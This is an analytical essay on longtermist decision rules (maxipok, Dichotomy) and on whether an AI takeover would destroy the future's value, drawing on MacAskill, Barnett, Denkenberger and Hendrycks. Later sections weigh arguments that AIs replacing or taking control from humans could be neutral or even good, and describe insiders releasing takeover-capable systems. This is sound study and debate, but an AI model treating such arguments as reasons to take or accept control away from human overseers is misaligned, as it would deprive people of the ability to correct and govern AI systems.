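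Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay *Beyond Maxipok* explains why the rule works as well as it does. People can rarely foresee the effects of their actions more than about a thousand years ahead. Extinction is an exception because it lasts, so avoiding it has predictable effects on the far future. The essay proposes aiming for another lasting state, in which the people or institutions that guide civilization reason well enough to correct their own mistakes. Because nobody yet knows what such a system requires, the essay advises against committing to any particular version now. A follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, gives higher priority to AI tools that help people cooperate and think wisely. By this standard, a ten-year delay would be more valuable if governments used it to improve how they make decisions.

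Maxipok has a practical advantage over more ambitious goals, because rivals can agree to avoid a disaster without agreeing on what future they want. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to build something that could kill everyone, but they are much less likely to agree on values or a way of choosing them. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination on superintelligence in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but also wanted practical solutions. The advantage is greatest for extinction, which everyone can recognize. Whether a surviving civilization is a flawed realization depends partly on values, as Bostrom acknowledges, and a government might regard its own permanent rule as an excellent outcome.

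## Whether futures are mostly near-best or near-worthless

Maxipok ignores how good a surviving future is, so following it exclusively makes sense only if surviving futures hardly vary in quality, or if nobody today can affect that quality. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject both possibilities in *Beyond Existential Risk*, and most of their argument concerns the first, which they call Dichotomy.

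They begin by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let b be a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal, and let x be the action they are considering. P and K are the chance of survival and the value of the surviving future, written *p* and *V* earlier. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, then

gain = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided. Together they equal P_xK_x − P_bK_b, the comparison used earlier to decide whether a delay was worthwhile. Maxipok includes only the first term.

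### A safer world that is worse

The same action can raise one term and lower the other, as in a case MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government. In this scenario, future bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% risk that one does so this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times.

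If K_b is 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in value, and the worse future subtracts 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world is better off without the government. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because a 5% loss is much too small to count as an existential catastrophe. On these figures, the government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by more than 5 percentage points, or if it made the future less than 1% worse.

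The result depends on how the value is lost. Suppose instead that the government had a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny that destroyed nearly all the future's value, and otherwise did no harm. The total would again be −0.04, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 99% to 95%, so maxipok would correctly rule out the government. The rule fails when an action makes the future moderately worse, so its defenders need a reason to think that moderately worse futures are rare.

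### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead raised this problem in his 2013 essay by distinguishing between speeding history up and changing its course. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it is hard to change now that a legal system depends on it. Beckstead called these lasting differences trajectory changes. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but there may be many smaller ones.

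He proposed replacing Bostrom's conclusion with a more general one, that what matters most is improving whatever features of the far future depend on choices made now. This gives more weight to broad efforts such as improving education, science and political institutions. Nobody can predict which small changes will last, so a plan that depends on one specific prediction is likely to fail.

Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle more probable by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and no longer helps anyone decide. He noted that permanent confinement to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he accepted that the concept is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from good to bad, and that values and global coordination might produce some such variation. Beckstead answered that his objection stands unless people can be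 highly confident that surviving civilizations end up close to the best outcome.

MacAskill and Assadi state Bostrom's condition precisely as a claim called Dichotomy. It holds if the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and if no action can move outcomes outside the clusters. Maxipok then follows if people can also change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. The best available action must then do nearly all its good by reducing existential risk.

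Dichotomy looks doubtful when stated this strictly. A permanent dictator with complete control could create a society anywhere between the best and the worst possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the strict version is implausible, doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it, and suggests a weaker one. In the weaker version, most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. (A lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave.) Lock-ins that bad would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already count them.

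Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions but thinks this weaker claim could still guide many decisions. If it is true, cases like the tyranny are more typical than cases like Strong World Government. Someone following maxipok would usually choose well, provided they looked for dangerous lock-ins as carefully as for extinction. They would still need another way to recognize the exceptions, and a proposal that concentrates control over AI could easily be one.

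### Convergence on good values

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%. It compares such a civilization to an object that comes close enough to a planet for gravity to capture it.

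Societies could also converge on something mediocre. If cultural evolution pushed every surviving society towards the same mediocre form, they would all have similar value, and only survival would matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary pressure could be so strong, because future people would probably understand it and could cooperate to resist it. A dictator would not face this pressure at all. The dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

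A more detailed argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they become richer. Their own needs are limited, but they can always spend more on improving the world. In the simplest mathematical version, a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. The function f flattens as x grows, while g rises roughly linearly with y.

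Suppose f is the natural logarithm of x and g is y divided by 100,000. The person spends the first $100,000 on themselves and gives the rest to moral causes. Up to that point, another dollar adds more utility if they spend it on themselves than if they give it away. With $1 million they give 90%, and with $1 billion they give 99.99%. A future civilization would be so rich that it might direct almost all its resources to moral causes even if its concern for morality were weak.

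Yet some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. A person may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. The wish to be the richest person alive is satisfied once someone achieves it, but if many people share that wish, they can compete for wealth without limit. Moral spending can also be misguided, for example if a civilization fills the galaxy with temples to a favoured god.

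People who want to do whatever turns out to be right seem most likely to converge, because they can exchange evidence and arguments and gradually come to agree. No amount of information will reconcile someone who cares only about helping chickens with someone who cares only about helping cows. The argument therefore depends on something nobody knows, which is how many powerful people or AI systems want to do whatever is right.

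Someone who rejects universal convergence can still expect a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. The essay also considers a route that needs only partial agreement, in which people with different values trade. Someone who wants one particular galaxy and someone who wants as much happiness as possible may both get most of what they want. But the result's value would depend on the terms of the trade, which people today might influence, so this route gives little support to Dichotomy.

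### An upper bound on value

The second defence of Dichotomy holds that a nearly perfect future is easy to reach because value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a common-sense utopia in which 100 billion people live happily at any one time, free to choose among many cultures, with no war and very little suffering. Their intuition is that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would be better than a guarantee of this utopia.

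The function tanh(*W*) can represent value with a ceiling, where *W* is total wellbeing in some unit. It rises towards 1 as *W* grows but never reaches it. A future with *W* = 3 has a value of 0.995, and making it ten times larger adds only 0.005. Most of the pleasant futures would then be about equally good. But if the people who have lived so far already add up to 3, the entire future can add at most 0.005, and longtermists lose much of their reason to prevent extinction. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it, but high enough that the world is not already near it.

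A ceiling also makes the value of helping people today depend on how many others have lived, including in ancient societies and on distant planets. If the universe contains many alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so someone who believed in a ceiling would value human futures almost in proportion to their size. The surviving futures would then no longer cluster around similar values.

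The most serious difficulty concerns suffering. Even if additional happiness matters less and less, it is hard to believe that additional misery does. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that would either make this hell ten times larger or painlessly end civilization before it began. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, using the technology is right only when the chance of the painless ending exceeds 90%. The paper gives this condition the wrong way round, as a chance below 10%. Terrible futures could then differ enormously in value, and making one of them less terrible could be the best thing anyone could do.

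The case for survival is also undermined if the value of good futures has a low upper limit but the disvalue of bad ones has no limit. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a happy solar system is close to the upper limit, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny probability of that outcome would make the expected value of humanity's survival negative. Some beings might end their lives rather than live in misery, but others would lack that choice, and this possibility cannot plausibly reduce the probability below one in 10²².

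A ceiling also doesn't guarantee that great futures are common. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, conclude that most plausible moral views, with or without a ceiling, place most achievable value in a narrow range of futures. One of their models treats the value of the future as the product of many factors, so failure in any one of them greatly reduces the total. If there are ten factors and each reaches 80% of its best level, the future achieves only about 11% of its potential. Raising one factor from 80% to 88% then makes the whole future 10% better, which is the kind of moderate improvement that Dichotomy rules out. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model omits futures worse than nothing, because every factor lies between zero and one. The objection is fair, but adding negative futures would spread the outcomes out further.

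### Uses of resources that far exceed the rest

A third defence, which needs neither convergence nor a ceiling, assumes that the best use of resources produces vastly more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, for instance, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilization that makes anything else has a nearly worthless future compared with the enormously good future of one that makes valorium. Their precise version requires that the other uses that do some good produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the near-best uses.

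Whether most futures are near-worthless depends on what future people are likely to make. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but it doesn't follow that most futures are too, just as General Motors produces cars even though most possible arrangements of matter are not cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But experiments on light, sound and weight find that sensation grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, so large physical differences produce modest differences in feeling. Both findings could be true if feelings vary little within one kind of experience but enormously between kinds. For example, holding a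 newborn might be far better than eating ice cream, but holding twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby.

People's choices suggest a smaller range. One thought experiment offers a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, with the rest of the ten years spent in a state no better than unconsciousness. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times better than the best moments of your life. MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is either better or not clearly worse. They add that people may be unable to imagine the alternative, since human brains did not evolve to feel as much joy as possible.

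They remain agnostic about this third defence, which seems right because the evidence is so indirect. The defence is even harder to assess if pleasure is not the only good, since nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, several groups with different aims might share the universe. Suppose one group controls 30% of the galaxies and uses them in the best possible way, while the others produce almost nothing of value. The future then achieves about 30% of its potential, which is neither near-best nor near-worthless. If the chance of survival is 90%, raising the group's share to 31% adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to expected value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The same reasoning applies within a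 group whose members spend part of their wealth on themselves and part on doing good.

Division among a very large number of groups could have the opposite effect. Suppose each group independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well. With four equal groups, the share of resources used well typically varies by about 23 percentage points across possible futures. With 10,000 groups, it varies by less than half a point, so nearly every surviving civilization achieves about 30% of its potential. Survival would then be the only thing worth influencing, as Dichotomy requires.

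This reply succeeds only if the groups are independent. If they all relied on AI systems trained by the same few companies, or if one treaty governed how they settled space, a single early decision could change the average for all of them. Starting with a few powerful groups would also leave more room for influence than starting with thousands.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be confident about whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who is unsure should give substantial probability to futures between near-worthless and near-best. Suppose you are 90% sure of Dichotomy, and a policy would make the surviving future 5% better if Dichotomy is false. If survival is nearly certain and the stakes are similar either way, the policy is still worth about as much as cutting existential risk by half a percentage point.

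That last condition is disputable. If the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, people should perhaps act as if it were true even when they think it unlikely. Whether the stakes are higher depends on how one compares value across moral theories, which have no common unit. If one assumes that stubbing a toe is equally bad under every theory, much more is at stake under a theory that includes valorium than under its rivals. The stakes are not much higher if one instead assumes that the best possible future is equally good under every theory.

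*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that the first method leads to absurd results. Someone might give a 10% probability to the best uses of resources being 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, and a 1% probability to their being 100,000 times better. The less likely theory would then contribute 1,000 to the expected value, compared with 100 from the more likely one. A still more extreme theory would outweigh both, and so on without limit, making the expected value of the best use infinite or undefined. This is a good reason to distrust the method, though no accepted alternative exists.

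A defender of maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue instead that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. That would support only the narrower rule Max-PS. MacAskill and Assadi also reject the premise that these other effects fade, because they think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### AI policy when the quality of the future matters

How much K matters depends partly on how far the future is likely to fall short of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% and the expected value of a surviving future below 10% of that best. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all existential risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising the expected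 value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

These figures measure the size of each problem, not how easy it is to solve. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. A future worth 10% of the maximum could also be wonderful by present standards. Someone who doubts that value keeps increasing so far beyond a common-sense utopia would therefore put K much closer to its limit.

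The design of a proposal to slow AI can therefore matter as much as its effect on risk. The table compares three invented proposals with a baseline in which the chance of survival is 90% and K is 1.

| Proposal | P | K | Gain from lower risk | Gain from a better future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause under a treaty that states must periodically renew | 0.92 | 1.00 | +0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |
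| A pause that gives one government lasting control of advanced AI | 0.92 | 0.97 | +0.020 | −0.028 | −0.008 |
| A pause that leaves the risk unchanged but produces fairer institutions | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0 | +0.027 | +0.027 |

Under Maxipok, the first two rank equally and the third has no benefit. On these figures, however, the second is worse than doing nothing and the third is the best option.

A pause can affect K even if it does not change institutions. MacAskill notes that a world that only narrowly avoids catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or poorly governed. If the worlds saved by the first pause were only half as good as the rest, its gain would fall from 0.020 to 0.010. Supporters of a pause should therefore consider what sort of civilization it would save.

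MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists work on "grand challenges" rather than aim only to reduce existential risk. A grand challenge is an event around which people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. For a billion-year future, 0.1% is worth as much as a million years. The ten years lost to a pause fall far below that threshold, but decisions made during the pause could exceed it. To reach the threshold, a law that made civilization 1% better for as long as it lasted would need about a 10% chance of lasting indefinitely.

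The priorities in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* include international agreements on the timing of AI development, clauses that require governments to reauthorize major treaties, and a wider distribution of power over AI. They also include the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Some of these measures postpone irreversible decisions, while others are meant to improve them.

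A concern for K can also affect when people want a pause. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant was surprised that MacAskill favoured pausing after AI reaches human level instead of immediately. A later pause could come closer to the decisions most likely to be permanent, and advanced AI might help people think them through. But waiting would leave less time to act if those decisions came sooner than expected.

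## Whether an AI takeover would destroy the future's value

The calculations so far have treated the future after a catastrophe as worth roughly nothing. That is reasonable for an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves a barren planet. But after an AI takeover, the AI systems would still exist. So Premise 4 of the argument for delay, that a takeover would destroy most of the future's value, depends on what those systems would do and whether their future would be good for anyone.

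### Replacement instead of extinction

Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that Bostrom's reasoning about astronomical waste applies to asteroids but not to AI, because AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably go on to build a civilization and might settle other galaxies. Barnett calls this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the cosmic future would still happen without them.

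If only those eight billion lives are at stake, the deaths during a delay are no longer negligible. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the wait. The ten-year delay would still be unjustified using the earlier figure of about 620 million deaths, since a one-point cut would save only 80 million expected lives. If AI would have prevented all 620 million deaths, a ten-year delay must cut the risk by nearly eight percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, which is about a million times the cut that the totalist calculation required.

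Barnett defends the assumption about prevented deaths by arguing that extinction scenarios rely on extremely capable AI, and that AI that capable could also cure ageing. A reader of the essay objected that curing ageing is harder because it is a narrow goal that someone has to aim at, while almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale could destroy humanity as a side effect.

People who care only about the present generation could still disagree about how much risk to accept. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for enormous wealth. The result holds only if the benefit of extra wealth shrinks slowly as people get richer. If it shrinks faster, people become very cautious, unless AI also lengthens their lives.

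The replacement argument does not cover every way AI could cause extinction. In the discussion of Barnett's 2026 essay, Toby Tremlett noted that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could survive without people. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too. Tremlett considers this unlikely, but the loss would be as complete as after an asteroid strike.

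### The fraction of value that remains

Let *V* be the value of the future if humans keep control, and suppose that a future after a takeover keeps a fraction *f* of it. If *p* is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and other catastrophes are set aside, the expected value of the future is

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*fV*.

Raising *p* by a small amount *Δ* adds *Δ*(1 − *f*)*V*. Reducing the risk of extinction of all intelligent life by *Δ* would add *ΔV*. Averting a takeover is therefore worth (1 − *f*) times as much as averting that extinction.

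The table applies this to a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk. It uses Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁶ on Earth over a billion years, and assumes that a takeover is otherwise unlikely.

| *f* | Value relative to averting the extinction of all intelligent life | Expected gain, in lives | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 trillion | 10 million years |
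| 0.5 | 50% | 50 trillion | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 trillion | 100,000 years |

Even if a takeover destroyed only 1% of the future's value, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would have an expected gain about 12,500 times as large as the 80 million present lives it would save. A ten-year delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.0007 percentage points to make up for the deaths during the wait. That reduction is still tiny, though it is a hundred times what would be needed if a takeover destroyed all of the future's value.

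The result requires a long future. If civilization lasts only 10,000 years with eight billion people alive at a time, about 800 billion people will live, and 1% of that is eight billion. The future loss is then no larger than the loss of everyone alive today.

Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the replacement argument works only if the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion, and probably by much less, and that such a close match is extremely unlikely. The threshold depends on how many future lives are at stake. With 10¹⁶ lives, a difference of slightly under one part in a million is worth as much as eight billion lives.

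This reply shows that a great deal depends on who controls the future, but not that humans should control it. If *f* is 1.01, the figure in the table's last row has the same size but the opposite sign, and a totalist has an astronomically strong reason to welcome the takeover. Supporters of delay therefore need reasons to expect *f* to average less than 1.

### Whether AI successors would be conscious

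A civilization of unconscious machines, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children", would be worthless if only conscious experience has value. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AIs would be conscious, and that their civilization would then be as good as a human one. Its expected value is 70% of a human civilization's, so averting a takeover is worth 30% as much as averting the extinction of all intelligent life. But if conscious AIs would have lives twice as good as human ones, the expected value is 140% and the argument favours the takeover.

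Barnett thinks the objection gives biology a special role without justifying it. The 2024 essay points out that many people believe both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of. In global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to many specialized processes at once.

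The octopus is weak evidence about AI because it evolved, as humans did, with a body to protect from injury. Even conscious AIs might have experiences very different from ours. Dylan Richardson, responding to Barnett, suggested that they might have only brief bursts of feeling, that they might have spurts of agony that end when a human gives positive feedback, or that all of them might form a single mind. Nobody knows how much wellbeing a civilization of such beings would contain.

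But a civilization under human control might also consist mainly of AIs. Barnett expects their owners to choose whichever designs produce goods most efficiently, as AIs would after a takeover. Doubts about machine consciousness then reduce *V* as well as *fV*, and they lower *f* only if a takeover would change which kinds of minds exist. A takeover might do so if humans would deliberately create conscious minds and AIs would not care whether minds were conscious.

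If a takeover led to widespread suffering, *f* would be negative. At *f* = −1, averting a takeover would be worth twice as much as averting the extinction of all intelligent life. But humans also create conscious beings who suffer. Barnett observes that people usually create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. That record makes human control less reassuring, though it does not show whether AIs would treat other minds better.

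### Whether AIs would pursue anything of value

A conscious AI might still devote the universe to something pointless. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Paul Christiano argued that people are too quick to compare AIs with children. He said it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations, such as an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through space and maximizes some strange equivalent of profit.

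Barnett answers that a goal can look pointless and still satisfy whoever achieves it. A person's wish for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but satisfying either could make a conscious being happy. In addition, developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even systems with unintended goals would probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

He adds that humans are not very utilitarian. They spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and many want to preserve wild habitats even where the animals suffer. AIs that cared less about wilderness could build data centres there and fill them with happy minds. AIs might also create a much larger population than humans would.

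A reader who works on AI safety replied that this overlooks how most value would come from agents who set out to create it. Such agents can produce far more good experiences from the same computing power than an economy produces as a by-product. Even two agents that both aimed at good experiences might differ a hundredfold in how well they succeeded. On this view, the future's value depends on how many resources go to people or AIs who want to do good, and on how similar their ideas of goodness are to one's own. The reader expects thoughtful humans to agree with each other much more than with AIs that have seized power.

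Barnett denies that altruism has this special importance, because an AI that gives itself an intensely pleasant experience adds as much to total wellbeing as one that creates the same experience for another mind. This is correct for a total utilitarian, but it assumes that AIs would want pleasant experiences. The reader thinks current training methods are more likely to produce AIs that want particular outcomes in the world. If so, they might fill the universe with those outcomes and very little happiness. Neither Barnett nor the reader has direct evidence about what such AIs would want.

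### Human values as the standard

Some critics deny that anyone can compare the two futures from a neutral position. They argue that humans can judge what is good only by their own values and what they would come to value after careful thought. AIs with different values would have no particular reason to create what humans would recognize as good on reflection.

An alignment researcher illustrated this in the discussion of Barnett's 2024 essay. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If these share the future equally, your values receive one thousandth of it. Suppose instead that AIs with *S* value systems chosen at random take over. The chance that your values are among them is *S* in a million, and if they are, they receive 1/*S* of the future. Their expected share is therefore one millionth, which is a thousandth of their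 share under humans, so *f* is 0.001 by your standards.

Random selection is too pessimistic an assumption if AIs learn from human writing. Barnett also thinks that creating good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of minds might adopt, so a takeover need not make that aim rarer. The researcher replied that pleasure, pain and empathy are probably part of why some humans become utilitarians, and that AIs may lack them. The dispute then returns to whether AIs would have feelings, which Barnett considers likely.

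Barnett also compares a takeover with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and their descendants will hold somewhat different values. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a set of ideas 500 years ago. Barnett argues that if people can accept such changes in values, an impartial utilitarian has no clear reason to find replacement by AIs much worse.

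The researcher answered that people have much more in common with their descendants than with AIs, so their descendants' values are likely to be closer to their own. The comparison shows that human values can also drift, but not that they would drift as far. Yet resembling present human values is an advantage only by the standards of people who hold those values. A utilitarian who thinks happiness is good no matter who approves of it still needs evidence that AIs would produce less of it.

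Barnett suspects that many supporters of delay care about preserving the human species for its own sake, a view he calls human species preservationism and rejects as a form of discrimination. He says its followers would, for example, postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. But a totalist would accept the same trade even at *f* = 0.99, where that cut is worth a delay of 100,000 years. The example therefore distinguishes both views from concern for people now alive, but it doesn't show which of the two a supporter of delay holds.

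Someone can also explicitly value humanity's survival as one good among others. That gives them a reason to prevent a takeover that kills everyone, whatever *f* is. But they then have to weigh humanity's survival against the lives lost to a delay, and the number of possible future people no longer determines which matters more.

### Ignorance about what AIs would value

Barnett considers the effect of alignment work, and of delays meant to allow more of it, unclear for a total utilitarian and plausibly close to neutral, because there is so little evidence about AI values. AIs might turn out better or worse than humans, so uncertainty alone does not favour keeping humans in charge.

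Even if we have no idea whether a takeover would make the future better or worse, humans who keep control can hand it over later, whereas a takeover is permanent by definition. Suppose that *f* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, so that its average is 1 and a takeover is neither good nor bad in expectation. If people keep control, find out which number is right, and hand over control only if it is 1.8, the expected value is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 1.4 times *V*. Even if they have only a one-in-ten chance of learning the answer and acting on it, keeping control is worth 1.04 times *V*.

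A defender of speed can object that people might never hand over control, or might use the extra time to entrench bad values. In this example, never handing over returns the value to 1, which is no worse than the takeover, but entrenching bad values could bring it below 1. The advantage of waiting also disappears if AIs are likely to be much better than humans, because every failure to hand over then loses most of the future's potential value. MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future will achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value leaves room for AIs to be that much better, but it does not show that developers would build such AIs by accident.

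### Whether human control would last

Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans eventually lose control anyway, prevention only adds a period of human control, very short by astronomical standards, before an AI future. Barnett therefore asked supporters of delay to show that delay would permanently change the far future, which he doubted anyone could predict.

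Let *q* be the chance that human control lasts after people avert an immediate takeover. The gain from averting it then falls from (1 − *f*)*V* to about *q*(1 − *f*)*V*. Denkenberger agrees that humans will probably lose control eventually, but replies that the stakes remain astronomical even if the probability of this is 99% or 99.9999999%. With *f* = 0.5 and 10¹⁶ lives at stake, averting a takeover is still worth 50 trillion lives at 99%, but only five million at 99.9999999%, far fewer than the number of people alive today. For the stakes to be astronomical at the higher probability, humanity would need a much larger future in space. With the 10²³ lives that Barnett takes from Bostrom, the gain would again be 50 trillion.

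Losing control later could also be better than losing it now. An early takeover by AIs with unintended goals might leave half of the future's value, while a later, deliberate transfer of control to carefully designed successors might leave 80%. Preventing the early takeover would then save 30% of the future's value, even if humans were certain to lose control eventually.

Someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects would follow Max-PS, the survival-only rule, instead of maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi note that this would change practical priorities, because Max-PS does not support work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked highest in *The precipice*. Under Max-PS, a delay that cut the risk of replacement by AIs from 10% to 5% would also have no benefit, but better defences against a pandemic that could end civilization would still be beneficial.

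MacAskill and Assadi reject the claim behind the rule because they think advanced AI could make power last. AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare later versions with the originals to check that their goals have not changed. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances between them, so whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

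The same methods could make either human or AI control permanent, so Barnett cannot assume that humans will inevitably lose control. This is theoretical, since no institution has ever had such methods. But a supporter of delay needs to show only that human control has a reasonable chance of lasting forever, or that a later transfer of control would go better.

### The charge that utilitarians would accept extinction

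Barnett accepts utilitarianism but rejects the usual case for delay. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by contrast, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that total utilitarians should not guide the development of AI, because their theory could recommend replacing humans with happier AIs.

Utilitarians value equal amounts of wellbeing equally, whatever species experiences it. If AIs could experience more pleasure per watt than humans, they would conclude that resources are best used to make AIs happy, even if humans went without. Critics of utilitarianism call such a being a utility monster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer "super-beneficiary", and describe a compromise that gives digital super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks that utilitarians who had to choose between the two groups would almost certainly choose the AIs.

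The arithmetic partly supports this worry. In a future of 10¹⁶ lives, 0.01% is a trillion lives, so a strict totalist who thought AIs made far better use of resources would regret reserving even that share for humans. Someone less than certain of totalism could easily accept the compromise, because it gives humans a great deal while taking only a tiny fraction of what the AIs would otherwise have.

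Hendrycks worries most about cases where nobody can guarantee both human survival and an enormous amount of wellbeing. For example, if voters decided to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control of society, AI company employees who believed that AIs would govern better might release systems able to take over, even at some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government should block it once AI systems can do most AI research.

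The evidence that many people would act this way is thin. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and that about another 5% would accept it because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, not survey results. The essay also lists people at AI companies who have personal or professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. Such ties don't show what anyone would do in a crisis, and Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of these people endorse extinction.

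There is better evidence that some utilitarians would hand control to AI. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for giving it to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI control with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

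The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* praised Hendrycks's essay as well informed and urged effective altruists to be ready to answer it. One answer is that a utilitarian who wants happy AI successors still has to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue its own goals rather than wellbeing. Utilitarians may also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would be miserable. Each of these is a reason to support a delay.

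Another answer is that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a moral principle. Impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves, even though they would not have liked that conclusion. Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may favour their own children, but critics think it could also justify favouring one's own sex or nationality.

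The reply about alignment answers the charge of recklessness, but people who support the same pause today could still disagree about when it should end. For a total utilitarian, the reason to wait disappears once AIs would probably create a better future than humans, even if the AIs would then take control. Someone who shares Hendrycks's view would continue the pause until humans could develop AI without losing control.

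## How long and how good the future would be

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years assumes that a surviving civilization will last a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts totalism and expected value but disputes this assumption. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think the world is very dangerous should expect less benefit from making one century safer, because a dangerous world probably won't last long even if it survives that century.

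### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad begins with a simple model adapted from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − *r*, that of the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

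*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

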